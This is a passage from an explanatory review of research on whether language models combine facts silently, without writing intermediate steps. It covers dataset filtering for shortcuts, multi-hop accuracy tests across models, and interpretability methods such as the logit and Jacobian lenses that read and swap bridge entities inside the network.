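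The resulting composability is somewhat conservative because guessable cases are dropped only when the full answer is right. Suppose a model knows both facts for 100 questions and answers 40 of them correctly, and 10 of those 40 are guessable. Dropping those 10 leaves 30 correct answers out of 90, a composability of 33%, even if the model did combine the facts in some of the 10.

### How much difference the filtering makes

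Yang and colleagues also checked Compositional Celebrities, a dataset from Ofir Press and colleagues, who introduced the compositionality gap. For 85% of its questions, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document in a single public corpus.

The 85% is the share of questions for which a shortcut is possible. Models may have used one on far fewer questions, because a single shared document among several billion need not teach a model anything. The share with a possible shortcut was 100% for questions about the rounded latitude of a celebrity's country, where the answer is a short number that could appear on almost any page.

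In a second comparison, Yang and colleagues measured the effect on scores by building a dataset similar to SOCRATES, with the same mix of relations but no protection against shortcuts. Average composability was about three times as high on this dataset as on SOCRATES. Subject-object shortcuts explain only part of the difference, because the unprotected version also kept guessable answers and answers in which the model had written the bridge entity first.

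### Countries and years

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models from nine families, including the best commercial models of 2024. The table gives composability without written steps for two of them. There were too few questions about cities and universities for reliable scores.

| Bridge entity | Questions | Share of dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 2.3% | 82.6% | 84.5% |
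| Year | 6,975 | 96.4% | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| University | 58 | 0.8% | – | – |
| City | 33 | 0.5% | – | – |
| All | 7,232 | 100% | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are low mainly because the bridge entity is a year in nearly all the questions. If country and year questions had been given equal weight, both models would have scored about 45%. A single score for silent composition therefore depends as much on the choice of questions as on the model.

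When GPT-4o wrote out its steps, its composability rose from 7.6% to 92.8%, and scores were high for both countries and years. Models almost never missed a question with written steps that they had answered correctly without them. When Claude wrote its steps and still failed, it had written the wrong bridge entity in 96% of cases. Telling Claude to think step by step "only internally" did not help, and it scored 6.1%.

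Larger models had only a small advantage when answering directly, but a much larger one when they wrote out their steps. In direct answering, on questions where the two models in each pair could be compared, GPT-4o scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2.4 points higher than the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash.

### Why countries might be easier

The small number of country questions cannot explain a gap this large. Even if only 100 of the 166 counted for a given model, chance would typically move a score of 80% by no more than about 8 points either way. The narrowness of the set is a bigger concern, because by the paper's counts 123 of the 166 questions ask for a national anthem and 36 for a country's numeric code. The 80% may therefore reflect how models handle questions about anthems more than questions about countries in general.

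Models might also have guessed the country from the name. Yang and colleagues used two models to filter out names that revealed the country, but these were weaker than the best models they tested, which may have used subtler clues.

A third possibility is that the proxy corpus missed documents that mention both the head entity and the answer. Yang and colleagues repeated the check for the country questions only, using Google Search, which covers roughly 400 billion documents. Composability fell by an average of 3% of its value, which would take a score of 80% to about 78%. The small drop is reassuring, but the search removed so many questions that only five models had at least 30 left.

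Yang and colleagues suggest that training text more often contains country facts already combined. A text about an athlete may mention the anthem of her home country, while few texts mention who won a Nobel Prize in the year someone was born. The researchers call this speculative, and they did not count how often such combinations occur.

A later experiment makes the idea more plausible. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The training text also included combined facts about some of these people, such as the birthday of a person's friend. In the most successful setup, the model correctly answered 76% of new two-hop questions about those people. For people whose facts it had only seen separately, it correctly answered about 1% of two-hop questions,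 even though it got 82% of single-hop questions right.

The form of the combined text also mattered. With only text that named the friend, accuracy stayed at 2%, but text that left the friend unnamed raised it to between 54% and 71%. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a small model can use a fact as a second hop only if the fact served as one in training. But these models were far smaller than GPT-4o, and it remains unknown whether real training data combine country facts more often than facts about years.

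Yang and colleagues also copied internal activations in one open model, Mistral 7B, from the end of a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" into an unrelated prompt, then checked whether the model output the bridge entity. It did so more often when the bridge entity was a country than when it was a year. This suggests that the first hop is part of the difficulty with years, though the experiment does not show why.

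### Tests since 2024

The SOCRATES scores are for models from 2024, and Greenblatt's later tests on questions of two to four hops suggest that newer models do better. But models trained on a known and limited amount of text still rarely combine facts without writing out their steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) asked models for the birth year of a person born in the same year as someone else. Most did little better than guessing. Only the largest transformers, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of background text were added. The bridge entity in these questions is a person and the answer is a year, so models don't struggle only when the bridge entity is a year.

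*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) found that the results of editing depend heavily on the method. When researchers changed the bridge entity by ordinary fine-tuning, models gave the right new answer to fewer than half of the two-hop questions. With a method designed to make the new entity readable inside the network, they answered 71% correctly. A memorised link would have produced the old answer, so the correct new answers are good evidence that the models combined facts. However, this shows only that models can combine facts after special training, not how often unedited models do so.

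### What filtering cannot exclude

Outside researchers cannot check training text that a developer keeps private. The head entity and the answer may appear together there, in licensed books, in other languages, or in artificial text generated from a database like Wikidata. Yang and colleagues think the artificial text is an unlikely source, because models that had learned the combinations from it should have scored higher when answering directly.

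The researchers could rule out hidden overlap completely for one model, OLMo 7B, whose developers publish its training text in order. For 110 questions, OLMo learned both facts, had never seen the head entity with the answer, and did not appear to be guessing. It answered 13 of these correctly at some point in training, 12 of them only after it had learned both facts. These few cases are the study's cleanest evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to combine facts without writing out its steps.

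Filtering also does little to rule out correct guesses based on partial knowledge. A model that knows only the decade of someone's birth could guess among about ten Nobel laureates and be right 10% of the time. That is more than the roughly 6% that the best models scored on year questions, and testing with the shortened prompts would not detect such guessing because they contain no clue to the decade. Such guessing cannot explain the country scores, because a model that knew only that a university was in Southeast Asia would still have to choose among 11 anthems.

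Other shortcuts do not depend on names appearing together. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes models that did arithmetic as if the order of operations didn't matter. They succeeded on examples with a fixed layout and failed when the order of the statements changed. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) found that even a one-layer transformer can learn to answer new two-hop questions, but it classes the transformer's method as a shortcut rather than step-by-step reasoning.

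Filtering can also make models look worse than they are, because it removes well-known pairs, including those for which a model does combine the facts, and leaves mostly obscure ones. Researchers also have to repeat the filtering for each generation of models. SOCRATES is now public, so a model trained on a copy of it could have seen every head entity alongside its answer. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by teaching models invented facts, whose combinations cannot have appeared in any earlier text.

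## How accuracy falls when the intermediate answer is not written

Another way to avoid shortcuts is to write questions that combine real facts nobody would have a reason to mention together. Greenblatt published a test made of such questions in January 2026. In one of his examples, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Plenty of texts give one of these facts, but few if any connect Tesla's age at death to radon.

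The test has questions of two, three and four hops, so it measures how quickly accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, as well as how much accuracy models lose when they cannot write down the bridge entity.

### How Greenblatt built the questions

Most questions begin with a smaller question whose answer is a whole number, such as the atomic number of an element, a person's age at death, the number of seats a US state has in the House of Representatives, or the answer to a trivia question. A program then puts that number into a second question, which might ask for the element with that atomic number, the state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of a Nobel Prize, an Oscar or the Miss America contest in the year 1900 plus the number.

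Longer chains continue from there. A state can lead to its motto, its flower or its number of counties, and most prizewinners can lead to the year or the day of the month on which they were born. A three-hop question about selenium, for example, has two bridge entities, 34 and Kansas:

selenium → 34 (atomic number) → Kansas (34th state) → "Ad astra per aspera" (motto)

Some of the later answers are also numbers, so the program can add another hop. One four-hop question requires finding Che Guevara's age at death, the best actress winner at the Academy Awards ceremony with that number, the day of the month she was born, and the US state whose place in the order of joining the Union matches that day.

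A model can't score well by guessing, because each type of question has so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. The same is true of the intermediate numbers, so a model that guessed Tesla's age at death and then named the matching element would do no better. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small, older model that should be decent at guessing, scored very low even on two-hop questions. Partial knowledge helps only slightly. A model that knew only that Tesla died between the ages of 75 and 90 would have 16 elements to choose from and would be right about 6% of the time.

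Greenblatt also left out links that are too familiar to count as a hop. For example, "17th US president" appears so often next to Andrew Johnson's name that a model may treat it as another name for him.

The test's main weakness is its narrow range, since the program builds every question from a short list of templates. Greenblatt also relied on the hops being unrelated and did not search training text for each pair of entities, which Yang and colleagues did for SOCRATES.

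### What counts as a direct answer

Greenblatt accepted only replies that gave the answer immediately or after one of a few fixed openings, such as "the answer is". Models hardly ever used these openings.

The main doubt concerns Gemini 3 Pro, which scored highest in the test. Greenblatt could discourage it from reasoning before it answered but could not switch that reasoning off. Greenblatt used the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and Gemini might sometimes have reasoned first without OpenRouter returning that text. Two results are some evidence against this. Gemini scored at or barely above chance on four-hop questions, which hidden reasoning should have made easy. The scores also hardly changed when Greenblatt raised the limit on replies well above 20 tokens, which would have given hidden reasoning more room.

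The results could also understate what Gemini can do, because it has probably rarely had to continue a reply that someone else began.

### Lack of knowledge does not explain the failures

Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in late 2025, each single hop on its own. It got 99.7% of them right. If each hop in a chain succeeded independently at that rate, accuracy on whole questions would be:

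two hops: 0.997² ≈ 99.4%

three hops: 0.997³ ≈ 99.1%

four hops: 0.997⁴ ≈ 98.8%

When Opus 4.5 could reason in writing, it answered 96.8% of the multi-hop questions correctly, and its accuracy stayed above 95% at every length. Greenblatt looked at the remaining errors and judged them to be the model's mistakes rather than faults in the questions.

When it had to answer directly, Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Claude Opus 4, which at its best got 31% of two-hop questions right. So although Opus 4.5 knows nearly all the facts, its two-hop composability is at most about 31%, and its compositionality gap is at least 69%.

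These checks cover only Opus 4.5. An older model such as GPT-4 may not have learned every Oscar winner's birthday, so missing facts could explain some of its failures.

### Accuracy by number of hops

The table shows the share of questions that each model answered correctly. The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts with no filler and no repetition of the question. GPT-4's performance may be slightly overstated, because it comes from Greenblatt's comparison of a wider range of models, which used whichever of three prompt formats worked best for each model.

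| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct | 9.7% | 3.9% | At or near chance |
| Claude Opus 4, direct | 17% | 5% | At or near chance |
| Gemini 3 Pro, direct | 46% | 18% | At or near chance |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with written reasoning | Over 95% | Over 95% | Over 95% |

Guessing can yield almost 5% on three-hop questions, so the scores of GPT-4 and Opus 4 are not evidence that either model can combine three facts without writing out the intermediate answers. Gemini's score of 18% is evidence that it can, because it is well above what guessing would yield.

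If models rarely fail on single hops, they must lose most of their accuracy where one hop has to feed the next. A chain of k hops has k − 1 such joins. Suppose each join works with probability q, independently of the others. Then

accuracy ≈ q^(k − 1)

Gemini's two-hop score gives q = 0.46, which predicts 21% for three hops and 10% for four. The three-hop prediction is close to the actual 18%, but the four-hop prediction is too high. The four-hop mismatch was larger when Greenblatt added filler, which raised Gemini's two-hop score to 60% and its three-hop score to 34%. A q of 0.6 predicts 36% for three hops, which is again close, and 22% for four, but no model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions. Independent failures alone don't seem to explain the poor four-hop results. The network may have too few layers left after the third lookup, or the four-hop questions may use harder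 links.

Success on three hops also depends on the particular facts. Gemini named the right flower for the state whose number matches Alexander Pushkin's age at death, but failed when the number was arsenic's atomic number. Greenblatt compared ten of Gemini's three-hop successes with ten of its failures and saw no strong pattern.

### Adding facts is easier than chaining them

Answering a two-hop question requires recalling two facts and recalling them in order. To test which requirement lowers accuracy, Greenblatt wrote questions that need several facts but in no particular order, such as Rosalind Franklin's age at death plus the number of crusades to the Holy Land. A network can look up both numbers at the same time and then add them.

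He then made the questions one step longer by asking for the element whose atomic number equals the total. The network has to finish the addition before it can begin the last lookup. The scores below include the gains from repeating the questions for Claude and adding filler for Gemini.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled numbers | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Name the element with that atomic number | 7.3% | 36.0% |

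These models can easily name an element from its atomic number when the question supplies the number. When they had to work out the number silently, adding this lookup lowered Gemini's accuracy by 53 percentage points and Claude's by 78. The questions with and without the lookup differ slightly, because Greenblatt left atomic numbers out of the sums when he added the lookup. This difference is unlikely to matter much, since models did about as well on sums that combined an atomic number with an age as on the rest.

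Adding also gets harder as the list grows. Greenblatt had expected models to get perhaps half of the five-number questions right, but adding had a smaller advantage over chaining than he had thought. The errors were often small, though. With six numbers to add, Gemini came within 10 of the correct total three-quarters of the time, although half the totals were 288 or more. Its totals tended to be too low, possibly because it sometimes left a number out.

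A near miss like this is useless in the middle of a chain, because the next step needs the exact number. If the network represents Tesla's age as roughly 85, the estimate is good but too imprecise to distinguish radon, element 86, from astatine, element 85. This may be partly why models have so much trouble with bridge entities that are numbers.

### Lookup tables in the prompt

In another experiment, Greenblatt put a table in the prompt for each hop, listing every possible value, so Opus 4.5 did not have to remember any facts. The table for a hop about the Nobel Prize in Physics, for example, gave each eligible year and its winner. The model only had to find a value in one table, read the entry next to it, and find that entry in the next table.

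When the problem and tables were repeated, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. It could therefore do at least three dependent lookups without writing anything down, even though it got most two-hop questions wrong when it had to recall the facts from memory. This is evidence against the idea that the network lacks the depth for two lookups.

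The contrast fits the earlier explanation about where the network stores its facts. Every layer can access a table in the prompt, but a fact in the weights is available only at the layers that store it. However, the experiment also simplified the task in another way, because finding an exact match in a list is easier than recalling who won an Oscar in 1966.

Newer models have done much better with supplied information. On a comparable test with chains of up to ten lookups, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly, while the earlier GPT-5.5 answered 63% correctly.

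### Better-known facts

Greenblatt also tested a smaller set of two-hop questions, limited to facts he thought would be more familiar. This set kept questions about the elements and the order in which states joined the union, and dropped those about prizewinners and state legislatures. With filler in the prompt, Opus 4 scored 52% on this set, up from 31% on the full set, while Gemini fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini did worse because it is unusually good at recalling prizewinners, so the smaller set left out its best category.

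Gemini was 29 points ahead of Opus 4 on the full set but one point ahead on the restricted set. Much of its lead may therefore come from recalling certain facts more readily, and the two models may differ little in how well they chain facts that both recall easily. Testing single hops would not reveal this, because a model passes whether it retrieves the name early in the network or only in the last few layers. On a two-hop question, that timing could determine whether the name is available for the second lookup.

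### Leo Gao's forecast

In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would still struggle to combine facts without writing out their steps. He turned this into questions on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events. One was whether, by 2026, a model could add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). A harder one was whether a model could name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, which is lead).

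Gao was wrong about the addition question. Greenblatt asked it 128 times each of Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and both were right every time. Two older Claude models also answered it reliably when the prompt contained worked examples or repeated the question.

The results on the harder question are less clear. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 got it wrong on all 128 attempts. Gemini was right 20% of the time without filler and 80% of the time with it. The question also seems easy for its kind, since Gemini scored only 36% on Greenblatt's full set of similar questions. Greenblatt also had to depart from Gao's terms, which required the model to always choose its most probable next token. Under that setting, Gemini responded to Greenblatt's prompt by reasoning before it answered. When Greenblatt allowed a little randomness and discarded the replies that contained reasoning, Gemini got eight out of eight.

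Greenblatt concluded that both questions should resolve to yes. But in September 2026 the researcher Subramani noted that one of Gao's markets still stood at 68%, months after it was due to close, and said he remembered no compelling evidence that a model of the period could do the task. The two questions differ in the same way as Greenblatt's side experiments. The first needs two lookups that can happen in parallel, and the second adds one that has to come after them.

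### GPT-6 Astra

Subramani's own test is the newest on questions of this kind. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra that month, and he compared it with its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. He wrote 24 prompts, ran each at least 20 times on both models, and told the models to give the answer as their first token. OpenAI's interface showed no reasoning tokens for any of the 540 replies from each model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

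Four of the prompts form a series. Each concerns a capital city whose airport bears an inventor's name. The model has to count the letters in that inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. The shortest prompt names the city, Belgrade. The next describes Belgrade as the national capital farthest down the Danube. The third also describes the Danube, as the longest river that flows through Ulm, and the longest prompt also describes Ulm, as Albert Einstein's city of birth.

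| Starting point | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein's city of birth | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Adding a hop does not always lower accuracy by the same amount. The step from Ulm to the Danube lowered Astra's accuracy little or not at all, since a difference of 8 points could easily be chance with 50 runs. The step from Einstein to Ulm lowered it by 42 points, although Einstein's birthplace is well known.

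Repeated runs show how reliably a model answers one question, but they are weak evidence of how it would do on others. Guessing is also easier here than in Greenblatt's test. Most surnames have four to ten letters, which leaves about seven elements, so a guess would be right roughly one time in seven. Astra's 20% on the longest version is hardly better than that. Its scores on the four-step and five-step versions are much harder to explain by guessing, but Subramani accepts that Astra may have skipped a step in some of his questions.

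He put Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one involves a fairly rare fact, and Sol's at two or three. Both models failed completely on a cipher that they had to work out from one example. No one has yet tested Astra as Greenblatt tested other models, on many questions with a known rate of guessing, but every model in his test failed at four-hop questions only eight months earlier.

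### Why Astra might be different

Subramani suspects that the improvement comes from a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers more than once before choosing a token. A name that emerged too late for the second lookup could then reach the earlier layers on the next pass, without the model writing it first.

This would explain why a fairly small increase in depth could have a large effect. Subramani puts Astra's opaque serial depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A second pass through the early layers might take a model from two hops to five, which doubling the depth alone would not obviously do. The loop would also carry far more information than the single token that a written step passes back.

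The explanation is still a hypothesis. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, discussed Astra's looped design under the label "architecture rumors". According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the change to Astra's greater intelligence rather than to recurrence. He finds this unconvincing because a more intelligent network still needs some way to retrieve several facts in order. Sol and Astra also differ in training, and nobody outside the company can test a version of Astra without the loop.

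### Whether the gap is closing

Before Greenblatt's test, evidence that larger models were better at combining facts without writing out the steps was hard to interpret. Balesni and colleagues compared leading models on real-world two-hop questions and found that the gap between writing out steps and answering directly might shrink as models get larger, but they warned that the larger models could have memorised more of the answers. Memorisation is a much less likely explanation for the rise on Greenblatt's questions from 9.7% for GPT-4 to 46% for Gemini 3 Pro, because those questions combine facts in such odd ways.

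However, Opus 4.5 did worse at answering directly than Opus 4, which came out earlier the same year. Opus 4.5 costs less to use and may be a smaller network, but Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models. If it is smaller, the drop would suggest that size affects direct answering more than the general improvement between generations does.

Mathematics problems provide a longer series of measurements. A model's time horizon is how long people take to solve problems that the model has a 50% chance of solving. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated Opus 4.5's horizon without written steps at 3.5 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had been doubling about every nine months. He had no human times for the problems, so he used Opus 4.5's estimates of them.

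The next two results showed no progress. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 2.4 minutes, or 3.3 minutes if the prompt repeated the problem, the same as Opus 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute, in measurements for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), found a horizon of 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol but 30.9 minutes for Astra. If the horizon had doubled every nine months from Opus 4.5, it would have been about 7 minutes when Astra came out.

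The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score. Anthropic attributed a similar result to leaked answers when Opus 4.6 did very well without written steps on the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, most of which take experienced people at least 10 minutes. Subramani had also suspected that Astra had seen the answers, but he dropped that suspicion after trying it on questions he had just made up.

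The accuracy gap between answering directly and writing out the steps has narrowed a great deal on two-hop questions, but it remains on longer ones, because models that write out their steps can handle far longer chains. When answering directly, the best model in Greenblatt's test reached its limit at about three hops, and Astra reached its limit at about five in Subramani's test. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had a much longer time horizon in mathematics with written steps than without, though it gave no figures.

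In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on chains of two, three and four hops. The number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, but the amount of training data needed grew exponentially. The researchers found a way to reduce the data requirement but not to remove it. If large models followed the same rule, developers could not expect to extend silent composition much by adding layers alone. Astra may be an exception if it does loop, since Yao and colleagues studied ordinary GPT-2-style transformers.

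A time horizon in minutes also cannot be converted into a number of hops. Subramani thinks people who knew the relevant facts could answer the questions Astra gets wrong, apart from the puzzles, in less than two minutes, though Astra's time horizon in mathematics is half an hour. A competition problem may have several parts that a network can work on at once, but in a chain about Einstein's birthplace, the network cannot identify the river until it has identified the city.

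## Whether the model works out the unwritten intermediate answer internally

Accuracy tests show that some models can answer multi-hop questions without writing anything first, but they don't show whether the models identify the bridge entity internally. To find out, researchers check whether the numbers inside the network represent the bridge entity while the model processes the question, and whether the answer changes when they replace those numbers with ones that represent a different entity.

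### Reading a bridge entity and changing it

At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The simplest way to read an earlier layer is to apply the same matrix there. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced this method in 2020 as the **logit lens**. If "Lennon" scores highly in a middle layer when the model is not about to write the name, the network probably represents Lennon at that point. The method depends on every layer encoding information in the same way as the final layer, which is roughly true of later layers but less so of earlier ones.

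In Patchscopes, a 2024 method, researchers copy the numbers from one position in the question into a placeholder in a second prompt, as in the Mistral 7B experiment on SOCRATES. Liu and colleagues' second prompt describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung in a few words each and ends with the placeholder. If the model goes on to describe an English musician, the copied numbers probably held information about Lennon.

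Both methods show only that information is present. Researchers use **activation patching** to test whether the network uses that information. They replace some of the network's internal numbers in one run with numbers from another run, or with an edited version, and let the model finish. If replacing the numbers that represent Lennon with those for David Bowie changes the answer from "Yoko Ono" to "Iman", the second hop must have used the bridge entity.

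A word can be readable inside a model even when the model's output doesn't depend on it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages in Spanish and other languages. When the passage was in Spanish, they could read the word "Spanish" inside the network whatever they asked the model to do. They then replaced that internal word with "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

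### What earlier studies found

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for each of the two hops separately in Meta's Llama 2 models. Their dataset, TwoHopFact, contains 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and looked up the first token of the bridge entity's name:

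recall score at layer ℓ = log softmax(W × norm(h)), read off for "Stevie"

Here h is the residual stream after layer ℓ, W is the matrix that turns it into token scores, norm is a rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. They compared this score with the score for a prompt about a song Stevie Wonder did not sing, such as "Thriller". The prompt that pointed to Wonder gave the higher score about 70% of the time, against 50% by chance.

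For the second hop, they adjusted the activations to raise the recall score. In about 60% of cases, this moved the model's prediction closer to the one it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The first-hop and second-hop effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

The 40% is weaker evidence than it looks, because two unrelated effects would coincide in 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of cases. On average, then, the prompts that led the model to recall Wonder were no more likely than others to be the ones where recalling Wonder helped. But results varied widely by question type. For up to 23% of the 52 types, the evidence for both hops was strong, with the pathway appearing in more than 80% of prompts. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

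In the smallest model, the first-hop effect was strongest in the last layer. The recall score there is just the probability that the model would write "Stevie" next, and no layers remain for looking up his mother.

Biran and colleagues examined this timing problem later in 2024. Using Patchscopes, they found that models usually identified the bridge entity in early layers, at the end of the phrase describing it, and reached the answer in later layers, at the end of the question. Sometimes a model identified the entity too late to use the layers that held the second fact. To test this, they copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue, a method they called back-patching. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, some choice of layers produced the right answer. A single fixed change to the model would presumably help with fewer questions,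 since the layers that work can differ between questions.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found a representation of Texas between those of Dallas and Austin, and when they replaced it with a representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was both combining two facts and taking a shortcut in the same forward pass.

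### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, published a much broader study that introduced the Jacobian lens. This method corrects the logit lens for differences in encoding between layers by measuring how a small change at one layer affects the last layer, averaged over many texts.

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Each entry gives the amount by which one output number changes when one input number increases slightly. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

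J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

where h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t, and h_final(t′) is the residual stream after the last layer at the same position or a later one. The average covers 1,000 text samples and all such pairs of positions. To read an activation h at that layer, they multiplied it by J and then treated the result like the output of the last layer:

token probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

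The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged.

Averaging removes effects peculiar to one text and leaves an activation's general tendency to make the model produce a particular word, either immediately or later. Including later positions helps find bridge entities, because a model that has identified Lennon may be ready to mention him even when his name isn't the next word.

One test question had Mars as its bridge entity and "red" as its answer. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively higher layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only word fragments lower down. A third method, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer. It gave "red" from 38% of the way through the layers and showed "Mars" only at lower ranks. An answer can therefore seem to arrive early because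 the method predicts the final output well.

The Jacobian lens has two limitations that matter for multi-hop questions. It can identify only concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the early layers lack such content or the lens fails to detect it.

### Changing the spider to an ant

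One prompt in the study was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues then replaced it with "ant", and the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

The exchange works because the lens gives every token its own direction in the residual stream. Suppose an activation extends 5 units in the "spider" direction and 1 unit in the "ant" direction. The swap makes these 1 and 5 and leaves everything outside the two directions alone. If the matrix V holds the two directions and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which recovers the amounts from the activation, then

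c = V⁺h

new h = h + V(c with its two entries exchanged − c)

A memorised link from "spins webs" to "8" could not produce this result, because the swap changes the animal without explicitly specifying anything about legs. Swapping therefore protects against this kind of shortcut even when nobody has filtered the questions for it.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true bridge entity. They counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top answer. The swap succeeded on 54% of prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

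These successes would be weaker evidence if the "ant" direction already contained some of "6". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly, exchanging "8" for "6", and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. If swapping the animal worked only because it also inserted the number, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the bridge entity took effect about 17% earlier, at the median. This suggests that the model used the spider before it had worked out the number of legs. The comparison covers only prompts on which the swap succeeded, so it doesn't show what happened on the rest.

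A sum with two unwritten intermediate results showed the order more clearly. To complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", a model has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. In Opus 4.5, the number 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and 49 in the final layers. The researchers then checked the order without the lens. They averaged the activations from many sums with a given intermediate result and used the differences between averages to change 21 into another number. The answer flipped only when they did this near the 71% mark. Changing 42 worked at about 79%.

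In Sonnet 4.5, they also put 63 in two different places. When they swapped 42 for 63, the model's top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they swapped 21 for 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If 63 had merely leaked into the output, the model would not have used it in a different calculation each time. However, the arithmetic problem includes all the numbers the model needs, whereas a question about Lennon requires it to retrieve two facts from its weights.

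The researchers also tried the same swap on several kinds of question. Replacing France with China made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 such swaps succeeded, including 42 of 48 for countries and none of 48 for numbers. Some number swaps may have been too weak, since doubling the strength raised the overall number of successes to 101.

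These prompts named the country or the number outright, so there was no first hop to fail. In SOCRATES, by contrast, models had to work out the bridge entity, and they did well when it was a country and badly when it was a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the part of the residual stream that the lens reads, or may represent them in a way that doesn't match any single token.

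### Which part of the representation carries the effect

The next experiment tested whether the lens had found something the network relies on or only something correlated with it. For 90 two-hop prompts, the researchers built a representation of each bridge entity without using the lens. For China, for example, they averaged the activations from prompts that pointed to China through different clues and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average across all bridge entities.

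They split the result into two parts. The first was the closest match they could make by adding together 25 of the lens's directions, and it accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation in the representation. The second was the remainder. They then swapped each part separately.

| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens's own directions for the two names | 60% |
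| The part of the averaged representation that the lens can express | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the part the lens can express held at its original value | 6% |

Swapping the remainder at one layer can cause later layers to write the new name into the part that the lens can read. When the researchers blocked that route (last row), most of the effect disappeared. The second hop therefore seems to depend on a small part of the representation that the model could also put into words, which makes that part rather like an unwritten sub-answer.

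### Taking these representations away

A successful swap shows that a new bridge entity can redirect the answer, but not that the model needed the old one, since it might have reached "8" in another way without the swap. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tried removing the representations. At each position, they found the ten most active lens directions and deleted the activation along them over a range of layers. They left alone the directions for any token among the ten most likely to come next in a normal run, because deleting those could have removed the answer itself.

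When the deletion covered the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 went from answering almost all the two-hop prompts correctly to answering almost none. It kept most of its other abilities. It usually predicted the same next word in ordinary text as before, and it did about as well on multiple-choice knowledge questions and at judging the sentiment of a passage.

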